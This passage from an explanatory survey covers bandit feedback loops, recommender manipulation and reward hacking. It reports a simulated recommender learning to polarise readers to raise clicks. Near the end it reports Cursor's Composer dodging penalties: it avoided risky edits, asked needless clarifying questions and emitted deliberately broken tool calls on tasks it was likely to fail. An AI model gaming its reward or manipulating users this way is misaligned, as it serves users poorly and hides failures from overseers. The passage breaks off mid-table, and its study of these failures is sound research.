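In the first case, A's average stays at 0 because the rule collects no more data on it. B's average can fall, but never to 0, because B has already had a click. If neither item gets a click at first, B gets the first one about 45% of the time, and the rule then never shows A again. These two cases alone give the rule a 29% chance of getting stuck on the worse item, where it loses 10 clicks per 100 views for as long as it runs. The problem isn't visible in the logs, because B's measured click rate approaches its true rate of 50%.

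More data at the start helps only to a limited extent. An exercise in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) shows that even if the rule first tries each of two arms a fixed number of times, it still abandons the better arm with a probability at least proportional to the difference in their expected rewards.

In *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) worked out when a greedy learner with some prior knowledge of how the rewards are related will fail. The answer depends on whether the true rewards have a "decoy", which is another possible set of average rewards in which a worse arm keeps its true average but is the best arm. In the example, rates of 0.4 for A and 0.5 for B are a decoy. Data from B cannot rule it out, because B's rate is 0.5 either way. If the learner knew that the two rates add up to 1.1, there would be no decoy, since learning B's rate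 would also reveal A's.

Slivkins and colleagues prove that, for finite sets of possible rewards, greedy learning has sublinear regret when there is no decoy. With a decoy, it can get stuck on it forever, though the probability may be very small. In contextual bandits, greedy learning succeeds if rewards are linear in the observed features and users are varied enough, plausibly because different users make different arms look best and so supply the missing data. This may explain the mixed results they found in earlier large-scale experiments, some of which showed greedy rules performing well.

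### What exploration costs

The usual fix is to keep trying arms that look worse. An ε-greedy rule picks an arm at random in a fraction ε of rounds. With ε at 10%, half of the random picks in the example go to B, so the rule loses 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.005 clicks per view once the learner knows that A is better. The greedy rule loses at least 0.029 per view on average. A constant ε still produces linear regret, so designers often reduce it over time.

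The upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm, whose contextual version Target uses, directs its exploration. It picks the arm with the highest value of

average reward so far + √(γ ln t / n),

where t is the round, n is how often the learner has picked the arm, and γ sets the amount of exploration. Take γ = 2, and suppose that by round 10 A has had one view and no clicks, while B has had eight views and four clicks. A's score is about 2.1 and B's about 1.3, so the algorithm tries A again.

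It is hard to measure whether the benefits of exploration outweigh its losses. *Exploratory creative pre-ranking* (2026) compared ways of choosing between versions of an advertisement by replaying logged data. Ranking by the best current estimate improved results by 9.51%, while Thompson sampling, which ranks by a random draw from the range of plausible values, improved them by 8.14%. The 1.37-point difference overstates the long-run loss from exploration, because the system cannot learn from the extra views in a replay.

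Ordinary A/B tests have a similar bias. Su, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, explain that when both groups of users choose from the same pool of videos, a good video discovered by the exploring system soon reaches the other group too. On one of the largest short-video platforms, they split the videos as well as the users, so that, for example, exploration for 5% of users covered only 5% of the videos. The exploring system reserved slots for new and little-watched videos. Over three months, about 50% more videos passed each reported threshold between 10,000 and 10 million positive interactions under the exploring system than under the greedier one. They counted only interactions after a video had stopped getting special exposure, so this is good evidence that the greedier system had been missing videos people wanted.

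Language-model agents can have the same gap in their data, for instance when developers discard a coding agent's failed attempts before training. *From Relevance to Execution Utility* (2026) studied agents that decide whether to execute a call and learn the call's reward only if they execute it. Randomly executing some calls they would have skipped improved the agents' predictions on average, but results varied widely between data splits. The comparison also left out the cost of the extra calls.

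### When the audience changes

The guarantees for UCB assume that the algorithm's choices do not affect who arrives. Shah, Blanchet and Johari (2018), in *Bandit Learning with Positive Externalities*, drop this assumption. In their model, each user likes only some arms and gives a reward of 0 for the others, and the platform cannot tell in advance what a user likes. The probability that the next user likes arm a is proportional to

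(Sₐ + θₐ)^α,

where Sₐ is the total reward from that arm so far, θₐ its initial popularity, and α the strength of the effect. Satisfied users thus attract more users like themselves.

Suppose two arms, A and B, each start with a popularity of 1, and α is 1. If B earns nine rewards before A earns any, the chance that the next user likes A is 1/11. Even if A's fans click 60% of the time and B's only 50%, showing A now gets a click about 5% of the time and showing B about 45%. These estimates are accurate for the current audience, but building an audience for A would have been the better choice.

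UCB has linear regret in this model and may never earn a reward from the best arm. Each time it shows that arm to someone who dislikes it, its estimate of the arm's value falls, while rewards from other arms bring in more people who prefer those arms. Random exploration does not fully solve the problem, because every reward from a worse arm also attracts people who prefer that arm. Shah and colleagues instead propose always exploring the arm with the least accumulated reward, which keeps the audience balanced until the learner is confident about which arm is best. For α = 1, regret then grows roughly as (log T)², close to the lowest rate any algorithm can achieve.

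The benchmark is a platform that shows the best arm from the start and so ends up with an audience made up almost entirely of people who prefer that arm. This counts as success if reward is the platform's only goal. A news site whose goal was to inform its existing readers could achieve the same low regret by replacing them with people who click more, which would be reward hacking.

In *Batched Bandits with Crowd Externalities* (2021), the arms a system picks also determine how many users arrive in the next batch. This gives the problem a state, as in reinforcement learning, but the system gets only one attempt, and careless exploration could leave it with no users.

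*Stay or Stray* (Shashidhar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) models a recommender with "popular" and "niche" users, who visit more often when it serves them well and less often when it doesn't. The recommender learns each visitor's type whatever it recommends, so no feedback is missing. If the two groups are hard to tell apart and the popular group's share of users is above a threshold, the system can converge to a state in which all niche users have left. The threshold changes as users come and go. In one simulation, it was initially 53.2%, above the popular group's 50% share. Both groups visited more often at first, so an early evaluation would have shown a healthy system, but the threshold then fell to 49% and niche users began to leave.

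They also analysed about 410 million interactions on a commercial music platform. Close to half of the users who mostly played niche music left, compared with a quarter of those who mostly played popular music. This fits the model, and a simulation fitted to the data also lost its niche users. But it does not establish that the recommender drove the platform's niche listeners away, since they might have left because the catalogue was thin.

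Such departures can improve a company's metrics. If a recommender satisfies 80% of users with popular tastes and 40% of users with niche tastes, and the groups are equally large, its average is 60%. Once every niche user leaves, the average rises to 80%, although nobody gets better recommendations.

### Data from where the system looks

A system's records of the people or places it serves may become distorted even if those people or places stay the same. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) studies software that uses past crime records to decide where to send police. It models the process as an urn with red balls for one district and black balls for another. Each day someone draws a ball, sends an officer to the matching district and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of that colour goes into the urn.

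The goal in their model is to divide patrols in proportion to crime. If officers find crime on 10% of visits to one district and 11% of visits to the other, the second should get about 52% of patrols, but in the long run it gets all of them. If the rates are equal, the split settles at a random value that depends on the initial balls, so the system never learns that the districts are alike. The error comes from counting crimes without allowing for the number of visits. In a simulation based on data from Oakland, the model sent every patrol to a district that should have received 56.7% of them.

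Residents' reports do not depend on patrols, so they reduce the distortion. With half the weight on such reports, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives the 11% district about 53.6% of patrols, close to the correct share. The remaining error is larger when crime rates differ more, which is when the software would be most useful.

Their correction discards some of the crimes that officers find. If one of two districts gets 90% of patrols, the system discards 90% of the crimes found there and 10% of those found in the other district. Let s be the first district's share of patrols, and let p and q be the crime rates in the first and second districts. The expected additions to the urn are then s·p·(1 − s) and (1 − s)·q·s, which are in the ratio p to q whatever s is. With this correction, a simulation of the commercial system PredPol fluctuated around the right proportions. The correction requires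 knowing how likely the system was to send patrols to each place, and it assumes that officers find crime at its true rate.

### Suppliers who game the ranking

So far the arms have been passive, but many belong to sellers, publishers or video makers who profit from being shown. Facebook's *News Feed FYI* (2014) describes posts with headlines that withheld information to attract clicks. The clicks moved these posts up in people's feeds, although in a survey people preferred informative headlines 80% of the time. Facebook responded by also measuring how long people spent reading after they clicked.

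Kleine Buening, Saha and colleagues (2023), in *Bandits Meet Mechanism Design to Combat Clickbait in Online Recommendation*, turn this into a bandit problem. Each supplier's item has a fixed average value μ to people who click on it. The platform announces its algorithm, and the supplier then chooses a click rate s, for example through a headline or thumbnail. Suppliers want as many clicks as possible. The platform wants clicks too, but it also wants the description to match the item. One possible measure of its benefit is

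sμ − λ(s − μ)²,

where λ is the penalty for a mismatch. With λ = 5 and μ = 0.8, the platform would like a click rate of 0.88, which gives it a benefit of 0.672 per recommendation. At a click rate of 1, the benefit is only 0.6.

Even a platform that knows every item's value has linear regret if it recommends the best one. That item's supplier has no reason to choose a click rate below 1, so it sets the rate to 1. More data cannot help, because the platform already knows the values and the regret comes from the incentives it creates.

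Their algorithm, UCB-S, adds a threat of exclusion. It recommends the item with the highest optimistic estimate of value after a click. It also uses confidence intervals for each item's click rate and value to detect when the click rate is too high or too low for that value, and then permanently excludes the item. If it has excluded every item, it picks among them at random. With K items and T rounds, regret is at most on the order of √(KT log T) in every Nash equilibrium, where no supplier could get more clicks by changing only its own click rate. Ignoring the logarithm, quadrupling the number of rounds only doubles this bound.

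The platform has to observe both clicks and what happens after them, such as a purchase or a rating, and know the click rate it wants for each level of value. The guarantee assumes that suppliers cannot fake the value measured after the click. If that measure were reading time, for example, a publisher could pad its articles. The guarantee also assumes that each supplier sets its click rate once, at the start, and Kleine Buening and colleagues leave open what happens if suppliers adapt during a run.

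In a simulation, four suppliers adjusted their click rates between runs of 50,000 rounds. Under ordinary UCB, all four kept their click rates near 1. Under UCB-S, the supplier of the best item moved close to the desired rate, while the others exaggerated more because they had less to lose from exclusion. UCB-S initially did worse than UCB because it excluded dishonest suppliers and fell back on random choices, but it did much better once the suppliers had adapted.

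Suppliers can also lie about an item's features. In Kleine Buening, Saha and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Linear Contextual Bandits*, the platform sees only the reported features, while its rewards depend on the true ones. LinUCB, the algorithm behind Target's layout, has linear regret in every equilibrium unless random choice would already do well, because every item always looks equally good. The proposed remedy compares the reward that an item's reported features promise with the reward it delivers. In the simplest version, the platform excludes an item once

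promised total > observed total + 2√(n log T),

where n is how often the platform has recommended it. With T = 10,000, an item can promise about 0.6 too much per recommendation over its first 100 recommendations without triggering the rule, but only about 0.12 over 2,500. The platform never needs to see the true features.

*MESHA* (Li and Zhong, 2026) shows that this check is not enough for finding the best option in a fixed number of trials, such as interviews of job applicants. Efficient algorithms interview the applicants whose features seem most informative. Weaker applicants can coordinate the features they report so that interviewing the best applicant appears to add nothing, and the algorithm never interviews that applicant. Feedback is missing, as in the greedy example, but here competitors cause this deliberately. Li and Zhong's algorithm gives all remaining applicants the same number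 of interviews in each stage and checks their reports against the results. Its chance of failure falls exponentially as the number of interviews grows.

Ordinary bandit algorithms can tolerate limited manipulation. *The Intrinsic Robustness of Stochastic Bandits to Strategic Manipulation* (2019) proves that if suppliers can distort rewards by at most B in total, the regret of UCB, ε-greedy and Thompson sampling is on the order of the larger of B and K log T, where K is the number of arms and T the number of rounds. Regret per round therefore still tends to zero if B grows more slowly than T. But an attacker who can also distort the best arm's rewards can cause linear regret with a budget of only about log T.

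*Clickbait vs. Quality* (2024) models creators who can invest in both gaming and quality, and finds that the two are positively correlated in equilibrium and in Twitter data. Ranking by engagement can leave users worse off than random recommendations, and can even produce less engagement than ranking by quality.

### Reward hacking or estimation failure

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that a hackable proxy does not always lead to harm. Evaluating a deployed bandit therefore requires checking both whether its behaviour raised the measured reward and how that behaviour affected the intended objective.

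| Failure | Effect on the measured reward | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy rule stuck on the worse item | lowers it | estimation failure |
| UCB loses the best arm's audience | lowers it | estimation failure |
| All patrols go to one district | none, since the urn has no reward | estimation failure |
| Niche users leave and average satisfaction rises | raises it | reward hacking, if the service was meant for them too |
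| Clickbait on a platform that rewards clicks | raises it | reward hacking |
| Suppliers misreport features | lowers it | manipulation by suppliers |

Clickbait counts as reward hacking, even though suppliers write the headlines, because the algorithm gets more clicks by promoting them. When suppliers misreport features, however, the platform does worse by its own measure.

A greedy rule stuck on B and a recommender full of clickbait can both show a steady click rate that matches the model's predictions. Giving every item a small random share of views helps distinguish them. If the rule is stuck on B, A will get more clicks in the random views, and a bandit that uses those data will correct the mistake. If the recommender is full of clickbait, the random views will confirm that clickbait gets more clicks, and only a different measure, such as a survey or what people do after clicking, can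 reveal the problem.

Choosing changes by noisy tests can also look like steady improvement. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) analyses systems that test several changes to a language model in each round and keep the highest-scoring one if it beats the current version. Suppose every proposed change really lowers performance by one point, but in 30% of rounds random error makes one look like an improvement. Performance then falls by an average of 0.3 points per round, while every accepted change shows a measured gain. Testing more candidates makes such mistakes more likely, and a larger test set makes them rarer. This is an estimation failure, because the changes do not raise the score on new data.

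## Recommenders: steering users towards what is easier to satisfy

Unlike a standard bandit, a recommender serves the same people for months. Some tastes bring in more engagement than others, and Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) give two reasons in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. The catalogue may offer more for one taste than for another, and people with strong preferences may engage more than people with mild ones. A recommender rewarded for later clicks can therefore get more of them by moving users towards tastes that are easier to satisfy.

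### Recommendations that change opinions

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, call it user tampering when a recommender manipulates its users' opinions to maximise long-term engagement. They analyse it with a causal influence diagram, in which arrows connect the system's decisions, the variables those decisions affect, and the reward. In the simplest diagram for a news recommender, the system observes a record of recent recommendations and clicks, then chooses an article. The user's response updates the record, and a new click earns reward.

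That diagram leaves out the reasons for a click. Suppose Alice and Bob have both clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends appear in the cover photos. Their records are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore add a variable for the user's opinions and interests, which the system does not observe. Opinions affect the next click, and articles can affect later opinions. This creates another route to reward:

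article → later opinions → later clicks → later reward.

They call user tampering "learnable" if it can raise the recommender's expected reward. A recommender "exploits" user tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what the same training would have taught it to recommend if recommendations did not affect opinions. Krueger and colleagues similarly distinguish between incentives that are present and incentives that a learner pursues.

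The definition of exploiting also covers harmless influence. A music service that spaces out a listener's favourite song so that she doesn't tire of it would qualify, because it would play the song more often if repetition had no effect on her taste.

Kasirzadeh and Evans distinguish user tampering from reward tampering, where an agent changes the rule that computes its reward. A recommender that changes a user's opinions changes how likely the user is to click, but not the rule, since a click is worth the same before and after. Several proposed remedies for reward tampering fail here because they assume that the hidden quantity they protect does not affect what the agent observes next. Users' opinions do affect their clicks, which is why click records are useful for recommending articles.

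Another remedy that could work in principle is to reward the recommender for the engagement predicted by a model of the user's initial preferences. But the recommender would then ignore the user's own changes of mind, as with the fixed reward functions discussed earlier.

### Polarising simulated readers

To test whether a learner would exploit user tampering, Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a service that recommends 30 political articles in a row to one reader. Each article comes from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and each reader has a probability of clicking on each kind. A strongly left-wing reader, for example, starts at 0.4 for left-wing articles and 0.1 for the other two kinds. The population also includes a moderate left-wing reader, a centrist and two right-wing readers whose probabilities mirror those of the left-wing readers.

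The simulation includes one way to influence readers. When a partisan reader sees an article from the opposing side, their probability of clicking on articles from their own side is multiplied by a random factor that averages above 1, and the resulting probability is capped at 0.75. The researchers based this rule loosely on experiments in which exposure to opposing views on social media increased polarisation.

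To illustrate the incentive, we can assume that the factor is always 1.1. Showing the strongly left-wing reader a right-wing article reduces expected clicks by 0.3 now, but it raises the click rate on left-wing articles from 40% to 44%, which recovers the loss within eight more left-wing articles. Thirty left-wing articles would get 12 clicks on average. Seven right-wing articles followed by 23 left-wing ones would get about 18, because the click rate on left-wing articles would have reached its limit of 75%.

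The researchers trained a recommender with a basic form of Q-learning and a discount factor of 0.999, so later clicks counted almost as much as immediate ones. They chose this method over the deep networks that companies use because it provably converges to the policy that earns the most reward. A deep network might have settled on a harmless policy even if tampering earned more.

They then ran the trained recommender 10,000 times with each reader. With left-wing readers, it mostly showed centrist and left-wing articles in the first quarter of the session, which revealed what kind of reader it had. In the second quarter it mostly showed right-wing articles, despite their low click rate, and in the second half it returned to left-wing ones. With right-wing readers, it followed the same pattern with left and right swapped. The centrist reader's opinions could not change in this simulation,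 and the recommender served their existing preferences. It used the same strategy with four readers it had not been trained on.

A much simpler policy did about as well. It recommended at random for the first ten articles, then stayed with the source that had the best click rate so far. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because the learner kept learning the tampering policy even though a safer one earned a similar reward. But the simple policy also showed partisan readers about three opposing articles by chance, so part of its reward came from the same polarisation.

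The experiment shows that a standard algorithm can find and use a way to influence people if one exists and the horizon is long enough. It provides no evidence about how real readers respond, because the researchers wrote the polarisation rule themselves. They call the environment "highly abstracted". In *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, Sparr (2022) extended the idea to operators who deliberately reward a recommender for manipulating simulated users. That would not be reward hacking, because the system would be doing what its designers wanted.

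### Forecasting preference shifts before release

In a paper that predates the work on changing reward functions described earlier, Carroll and colleagues propose that companies estimate how a new recommender will change its users before releasing it. The method uses logs of the lists users saw and the items they chose.

1. A neural network estimates a user's current preferences from the user's history. Preferences do not appear in the logs, so the network learns by predicting the next choice, using an assumed formula for how people choose according to their preferences.
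2. The new recommender produces a list for a simulated user, and the estimated preferences determine which item that user is likely to choose.
3. The simulation adds the list and the choice to the history, estimates the preferences again, and repeats the process.

Repeating this for many users gives a forecast of how their preferences would develop. The network has to predict responses to sequences of recommendations that nobody has seen yet, so the forecast is more credible if the logs come from many different recommenders.

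The company also has to decide which changes are undesirable. Carroll and colleagues do this indirectly, by defining "safe shifts", which are changes in a user's preferences that the designers are willing to trust, and treating large departures from them as warnings. The simplest safe shift is no change from the user's initial preferences. Another is the "natural" shift, which they approximate by the preferences a user would develop with random recommendations. They measure the departure by how much more engaging the chosen items are under the user's new preferences than under the safe ones. If a playlist scores 8 under a listener's current tastes but 3 under her natural tastes, the departure is 5.

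To discourage such departures during training, they score every chosen item by all three sets of preferences:

objective = current engagement + ν₁ × engagement under initial preferences + ν₂ × engagement under natural preferences.

The weights ν₁ and ν₂ set how much the safe preferences count. The added terms give little reward for an item that appeals only to a user whose tastes the recommender has changed.

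They tested the method on simulated users whose tastes were represented as directions on a circle. All the users started near 130 degrees. Their choices were less random near 80 and 270 degrees, so a recommender could get more engagement by shifting their tastes to those directions. The table gives total scores over a session, averaged over 1,000 runs, with each term weighted equally.

| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences | Sum |
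|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The ordinary long-term recommender got 31% more engagement than the myopic one, but it did so by choosing items that had zero or negative value under the preferences users would otherwise have had. The myopic recommender had no incentive to change users' preferences, but it still shifted them to a lesser degree.

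With the penalty, the long-term recommender stayed much closer to the safe preferences. It also lost 30% of its engagement, which Carroll and colleagues describe as slight, and fell below even the ordinary myopic recommender. Few companies would accept that loss voluntarily. The improvement in the sum is weaker evidence than it looks, because the penalised recommenders were trained on exactly that sum. It shows that the optimisation worked, but the argument that users are better off depends on the choice of safe shifts.

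Those results used the simulation's true rules for how preferences change, which no company would know. When the researchers trained on their learned model of users instead, the true sums were 15.52 with the penalty and 3.36 without it, while the learned model estimated 15.15 and 7.17. It ranked the two recommenders correctly but missed much of the damage done by the unpenalised one, estimating a score of 1.48 for natural preferences when the true score was −1.83. A recommender that pushes users far from their usual behaviour also takes them away from the histories in the logs, which may be why the estimates were less accurate for the more harmful recommender.

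Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which the incentive to steer users would lead reinforcement learning to produce that behaviour, and they acknowledge that real settings may differ. Random recommendations are also an imperfect stand-in for having no recommender, because if most of a catalogue is clickbait, a random selection from it will be mostly clickbait.

### The sleep-reminder experiment

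Both of these studies used only simulated users. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) analysed an experiment on real ones, run by a Chinese short-video platform with more than 400 million daily users. In spring 2022, the platform held a week-long campaign against late-night viewing, for which 28 celebrities recorded short videos encouraging people to go to sleep. For a randomly chosen 10% of users, the platform raised the ranking scores of these videos between 1 and 5 am, until one had appeared in the user's feed.

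Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 users from this group with 100,000 others. About 18% of the first group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the second. During the campaign, the first group's late-night use was 14.75% higher than the second's, and its total use was 2.18% higher. These averages include the many users who never received a reminder. The researchers estimate that late-night use rose by 93% among those who received one because of the boost.

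Late-night use was still 6.9% higher in the first week after the campaign and 3.6% higher in the eighth. Total use stayed 0.8 to 1.0% higher for six weeks, after which the difference was too small to detect. Some of those six weekly estimates are only marginally significant. Both groups shared a recommender, so some of the effect may have spread to the comparison group and made these figures too low.

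Luo and colleagues suggest that the campaign supplied data the recommender lacked. The recommender had rarely shown celebrity videos to some people who would have liked them, so it had little evidence of their interest. A greedy bandit gets stuck on the worse item for the same reason. The reminders produced new responses, the platform retrained the recommender on them, and it kept showing related videos after the boost ended.

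In their model, m is the platform's estimate of a user's taste for a category, θ is the user's true taste, and ω is the weight of new data, between 0 and 1. New data move the estimate by ω|θ − m| on average. The platform changes its recommendations only if

ω|θ − m| > Δ,

where Δ is a threshold that represents the cost and trouble of an update. Suppose θ is 0.5, m is 0.3 and Δ is 0.05. Routine data with a weight of 0.1 would move the estimate by 0.02, and the recommendations would stay the same. Campaign data with a weight of 0.5 would move it by 0.1, enough to change them. These numbers are invented, and the researchers do not treat the threshold as something they could observe in the platform's system.

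They inferred the retraining from its apparent effects. The mix of recommended videos changed during the campaign and remained different for the next eight weeks. In both periods, for example, the share of gaming videos was 3.9% above its previous level, while the share of videos about books was 2.4% below. Categories that had often appeared alongside celebrity content before the campaign tended to gain the most. This fits a recommender that generalised from the responses to the reminders, although the celebrity category itself gained only 1.5% during the campaign and 0.6% afterwards.

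A rival explanation is that the reminders worked as advertisements for celebrity entertainment. To test this, Luo and colleagues separated the number of videos the platform recommended in each category from the share of those videos that users played. The share played rose in almost every category, and the increase was not significantly related to how closely a category was linked to celebrities. Advertisements should have raised the share mainly in the related categories, so they think the recommender became better at choosing videos within each category. Live-stream viewing, which is outside the short-video recommender, did not change. This makes it less likely that the celebrities simply made people fonder of the app.

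Another test is less convincing. The researchers expected the largest change among people who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content, because the recommender would have been least certain about them. The celebrity share of recommendations rose most in the two groups just below the top fifth, by 1.1% and 1.7%, but the differences between these groups and the top fifth were not statistically significant.

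Luo and colleagues argue that persuasion or novelty would have had brief effects, and that habit would have repeated old viewing patterns instead of changing the mix of videos. Habit seems a more plausible explanation than they allow. People who stay up late for a week may keep doing so for a while, and the decline from 6.9% to 3.6% could reflect that habit fading. If people prefer games and anime at night, staying up later would also change their overall mix of videos, even with the same recommender. Comparing the two groups' feeds at the same hour would help separate these explanations. However, a single short video in a feed of about 400 a day seems unlikely to have had such a large effect unless the recommender amplified it.

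If the proposed mechanism is right, the experiment shows a feedback loop exploiting demand it had discovered, but it does not by itself show planned manipulation. The platform decided to show the reminders, and the recommender could have learned users' tastes more accurately without changing them.

It may still have been reward hacking, since engagement rose and so did late-night viewing, which the campaign publicly aimed to reduce. Data on sleep or well-being would have made the case clearer, but the researchers had none. The reminders may also have worked as intended for some people. Among those who had not used the app at night in the week before the campaign, late-night use was about 2% lower in the boosted group, a marginally significant difference.

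### Two simulations of diversity

Retraining could also narrow what people consume even if the system has no incentive to steer them, but two simulations by largely the same team seem to give conflicting results. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) found that recommendations made each person's purchases more diverse but collective purchases less diverse. Four months later, *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) found that individual diversity declines over time.

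Both simulations start from real Amazon purchase records, and the later one adds listening records from the music service Last.fm. They cover two years of simulated choices and retrain the recommender every month. An "adoption rate" sets how often users choose from a list of 20 recommendations. Otherwise, users choose from a mixture of generally popular items, items they have often chosen before, and unfamiliar ones.

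The researchers measure diversity with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when someone consumes all of their items equally often and rises as consumption concentrates on a few. It measures evenness rather than the number of different items. Someone who buys two products five times each has a coefficient of 0. Someone who buys one product eleven times and nine others once each has a coefficient of 0.45, despite buying five times as many different products.

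The 2025 simulation compared different adoption rates at the end of the two years. The average individual coefficient was between 11% and 35% lower at full adoption than at none, depending on the recommender. For most recommenders, purchases across the whole population became more concentrated as adoption rose, because people branched out towards the same popular items. The 2026 simulation instead held the adoption rate fixed and followed users over time, and the individual coefficient rose throughout the two years at every rate.

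These findings are compatible. As an invented example, suppose the coefficient rises from 0.4 to 0.6 without recommendations and from 0.3 to 0.5 with them. Consumption becomes less even in both groups, but users with recommendations still end up with more even consumption than those without. This follows the pattern in the later simulation, where higher adoption mainly lowered the starting level.

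Barlacchi and colleagues conclude in the later paper that the apparent gain in individual diversity is illusory. This conclusion is too strong, because they also tested an adoption rate of zero, and if consumption narrows even when nobody follows a recommendation, the recommender cannot be the only cause. The simulated users often return to items they have chosen before, which may be enough to produce the trend. Isolating the recommender's effect requires comparing users with and without recommendations at the same point in time, as the 2025 simulation did. The comparison over time is more useful for predicting what a user will experience.

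Collective concentration also depended on the product. With one recommender, the collective coefficient for Amazon purchases rose from 0.71 with no adoption to 0.95 with full adoption, while the changes for Last.fm were mild. Studies of real users also have mixed results. Barlacchi and colleagues cite a field experiment by Lee and Hosanagar at an online retailer that found the same combination of higher individual and lower collective diversity, but also studies of Spotify in which recommendations reduced the diversity of individual listening.

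### Do live recommenders change preferences?

What people consume is only indirect evidence of what they want or believe. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) measured opinions directly in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In 2023, they randomly assigned active American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks. Nearly 5,000 people took part, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026).

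*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* reports that switching users from the chronological to the algorithmic feed increased engagement and moved their opinions in a conservative direction. They became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation and immigration, and 5.5 points more likely to regard the criminal investigations into Donald Trump as unacceptable. Switching from the algorithmic to the chronological feed had no comparable effect.

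A plausible explanation for the asymmetry is that the algorithm changed which accounts people followed. It led them to follow conservative activists, and they kept following these accounts after it was turned off, according to the University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works. A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a person follows, so the algorithm still partly affected what people saw.

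During the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta turned off Facebook's algorithm for some users and, according to Bocconi University's summary of the study, found no measurable effect on their political attitudes. On X, turning the algorithm on did affect users' attitudes, but turning it off had no comparable effect. An experiment that removes an algorithm from people who have used it for years can therefore miss changes that happened when they first used it. This makes the Facebook result less reassuring, although it does not prove that Facebook's algorithm ever changed anyone's politics.

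The X experiment does not show that a learning system steered users. It compared a whole algorithm with a chronological feed, so it cannot show why the algorithm favoured the content it did. Engagement and opinions both changed, but users who became more conservative may not have been any easier to satisfy. To establish reward hacking, researchers would need evidence that the change in opinions itself raised engagement, and that training or selection favoured the algorithm for that reason.

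Sceptics can make a good case from this gap. In the simulations of steering, the researchers wrote the rules that rewarded influence, and Carroll and colleagues noted in 2022 that nobody had measured how much manipulative influence occurs in practice. Users' existing tastes can explain the sleep-reminder results. On X, opinions about current issues moved by a few points, while self-reported partisanship did not change. Barlacchi and colleagues cite an audit that found increasingly extreme content along chains of YouTube recommendations, but such audits show what the system offers, not whether viewers' preferences change.

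The sceptics' best argument is that a real recommender would have difficulty learning to steer users. In the simulation, the learner chose among three sources for 30 steps, and one kind of article strongly affected later clicks. A real user sees hundreds of videos a day and is also influenced by friends, work and other media. Any one recommendation probably has a tiny effect on that person's tastes a month later, and this effect would be hard to distinguish from noise during training.

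This argument is more persuasive for learning from individual histories than for selection between versions. Averages over many users can reveal effects too small to see in any one user. With 200,000 users, Luo and colleagues could detect differences in total use of about 1%, and a platform with hundreds of millions of users can detect much smaller ones. A long enough A/B test could therefore act as an outer loop that favours a version because it shifts users' tastes slightly in a profitable direction. Seven weeks may also be too short for deeper preferences to change, as the University of St.Gallen suggests for partisanship. Slow changes in preferences are therefore possible but unconfirmed, and longer experiments could test for them.

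## Assistants and coding agents trained on their users' reactions

Unlike a recommender, which chooses from a catalogue, an assistant writes its own replies and often acts on the user's behalf. This gives it more ways to earn approval without doing the job, such as flattering the user, avoiding difficult requests or hiding a failure. It can also earn that approval within minutes, from the reaction to a single reply, without changing the user's tastes over several months as a recommender might.

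### Composer's five-hour loop

Cursor trains its coding assistant, Composer, on live use as well as on the simulated tasks described earlier. Jackson and colleagues explain that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person directing it, so training on real sessions avoids errors introduced by simulating the user.

Each round starts with billions of tokens (word fragments) from interactions with the current checkpoint. Cursor turns users' responses into rewards, adjusts all the model's weights, and runs the new checkpoint through its evaluations, including a benchmark called CursorBench. If nothing has become significantly worse, Cursor releases the checkpoint. This takes about five hours, which keeps the data on-policy or nearly on-policy. Each update needs a large batch of data because the reward is noisy. Jackson and colleagues think that training on data from older checkpoints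 would make over-optimisation more likely.

In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the live training increased the edits that stayed in users' code by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13% and response times by 10.3%. Whether an edit stays in the code is a better proxy than whether the user accepts it, which Cursor Tab's reward uses. But if Cursor measures retention per edit, a model could also raise the figure by avoiding risky edits, and at one point Composer learned to avoid them.

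Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, so it received no penalty for code it did not write. It learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting edits that might go wrong. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but because of a quirk, the reward function never made asking the worse choice, however often Composer did it. The editing rate would have fallen steeply without a correction, but Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward function.

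Composer also learned to exploit a rule about broken tool calls. It uses tools to read files and run commands, and Cursor originally discarded any example with a broken call from training. Composer began to emit broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the negative reward. Cursor fixed this by including broken calls in the training data as failures.

### How an unscored action becomes more common

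In both hacks, the model replaced an action that could be penalized with one that couldn't. A hypothetical example with invented numbers shows how this can happen even if no update rewards the unscored action.

Suppose that on a certain kind of hard task, the model attempts an edit 95% of the time and emits a broken tool call 5% of the time. An attempt succeeds in one case out of five. Success earns 1 and failure −1, so the average reward for an attempt is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. Discarding the broken calls has the same effect as giving them a reward of 0. Each update multiplies an action's probability by

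e^(0.5 × average reward)

and then rescales the two probabilities so that they add up to 1.

| Updates | Share of broken calls if Cursor discards them | Share if they earn −1 |
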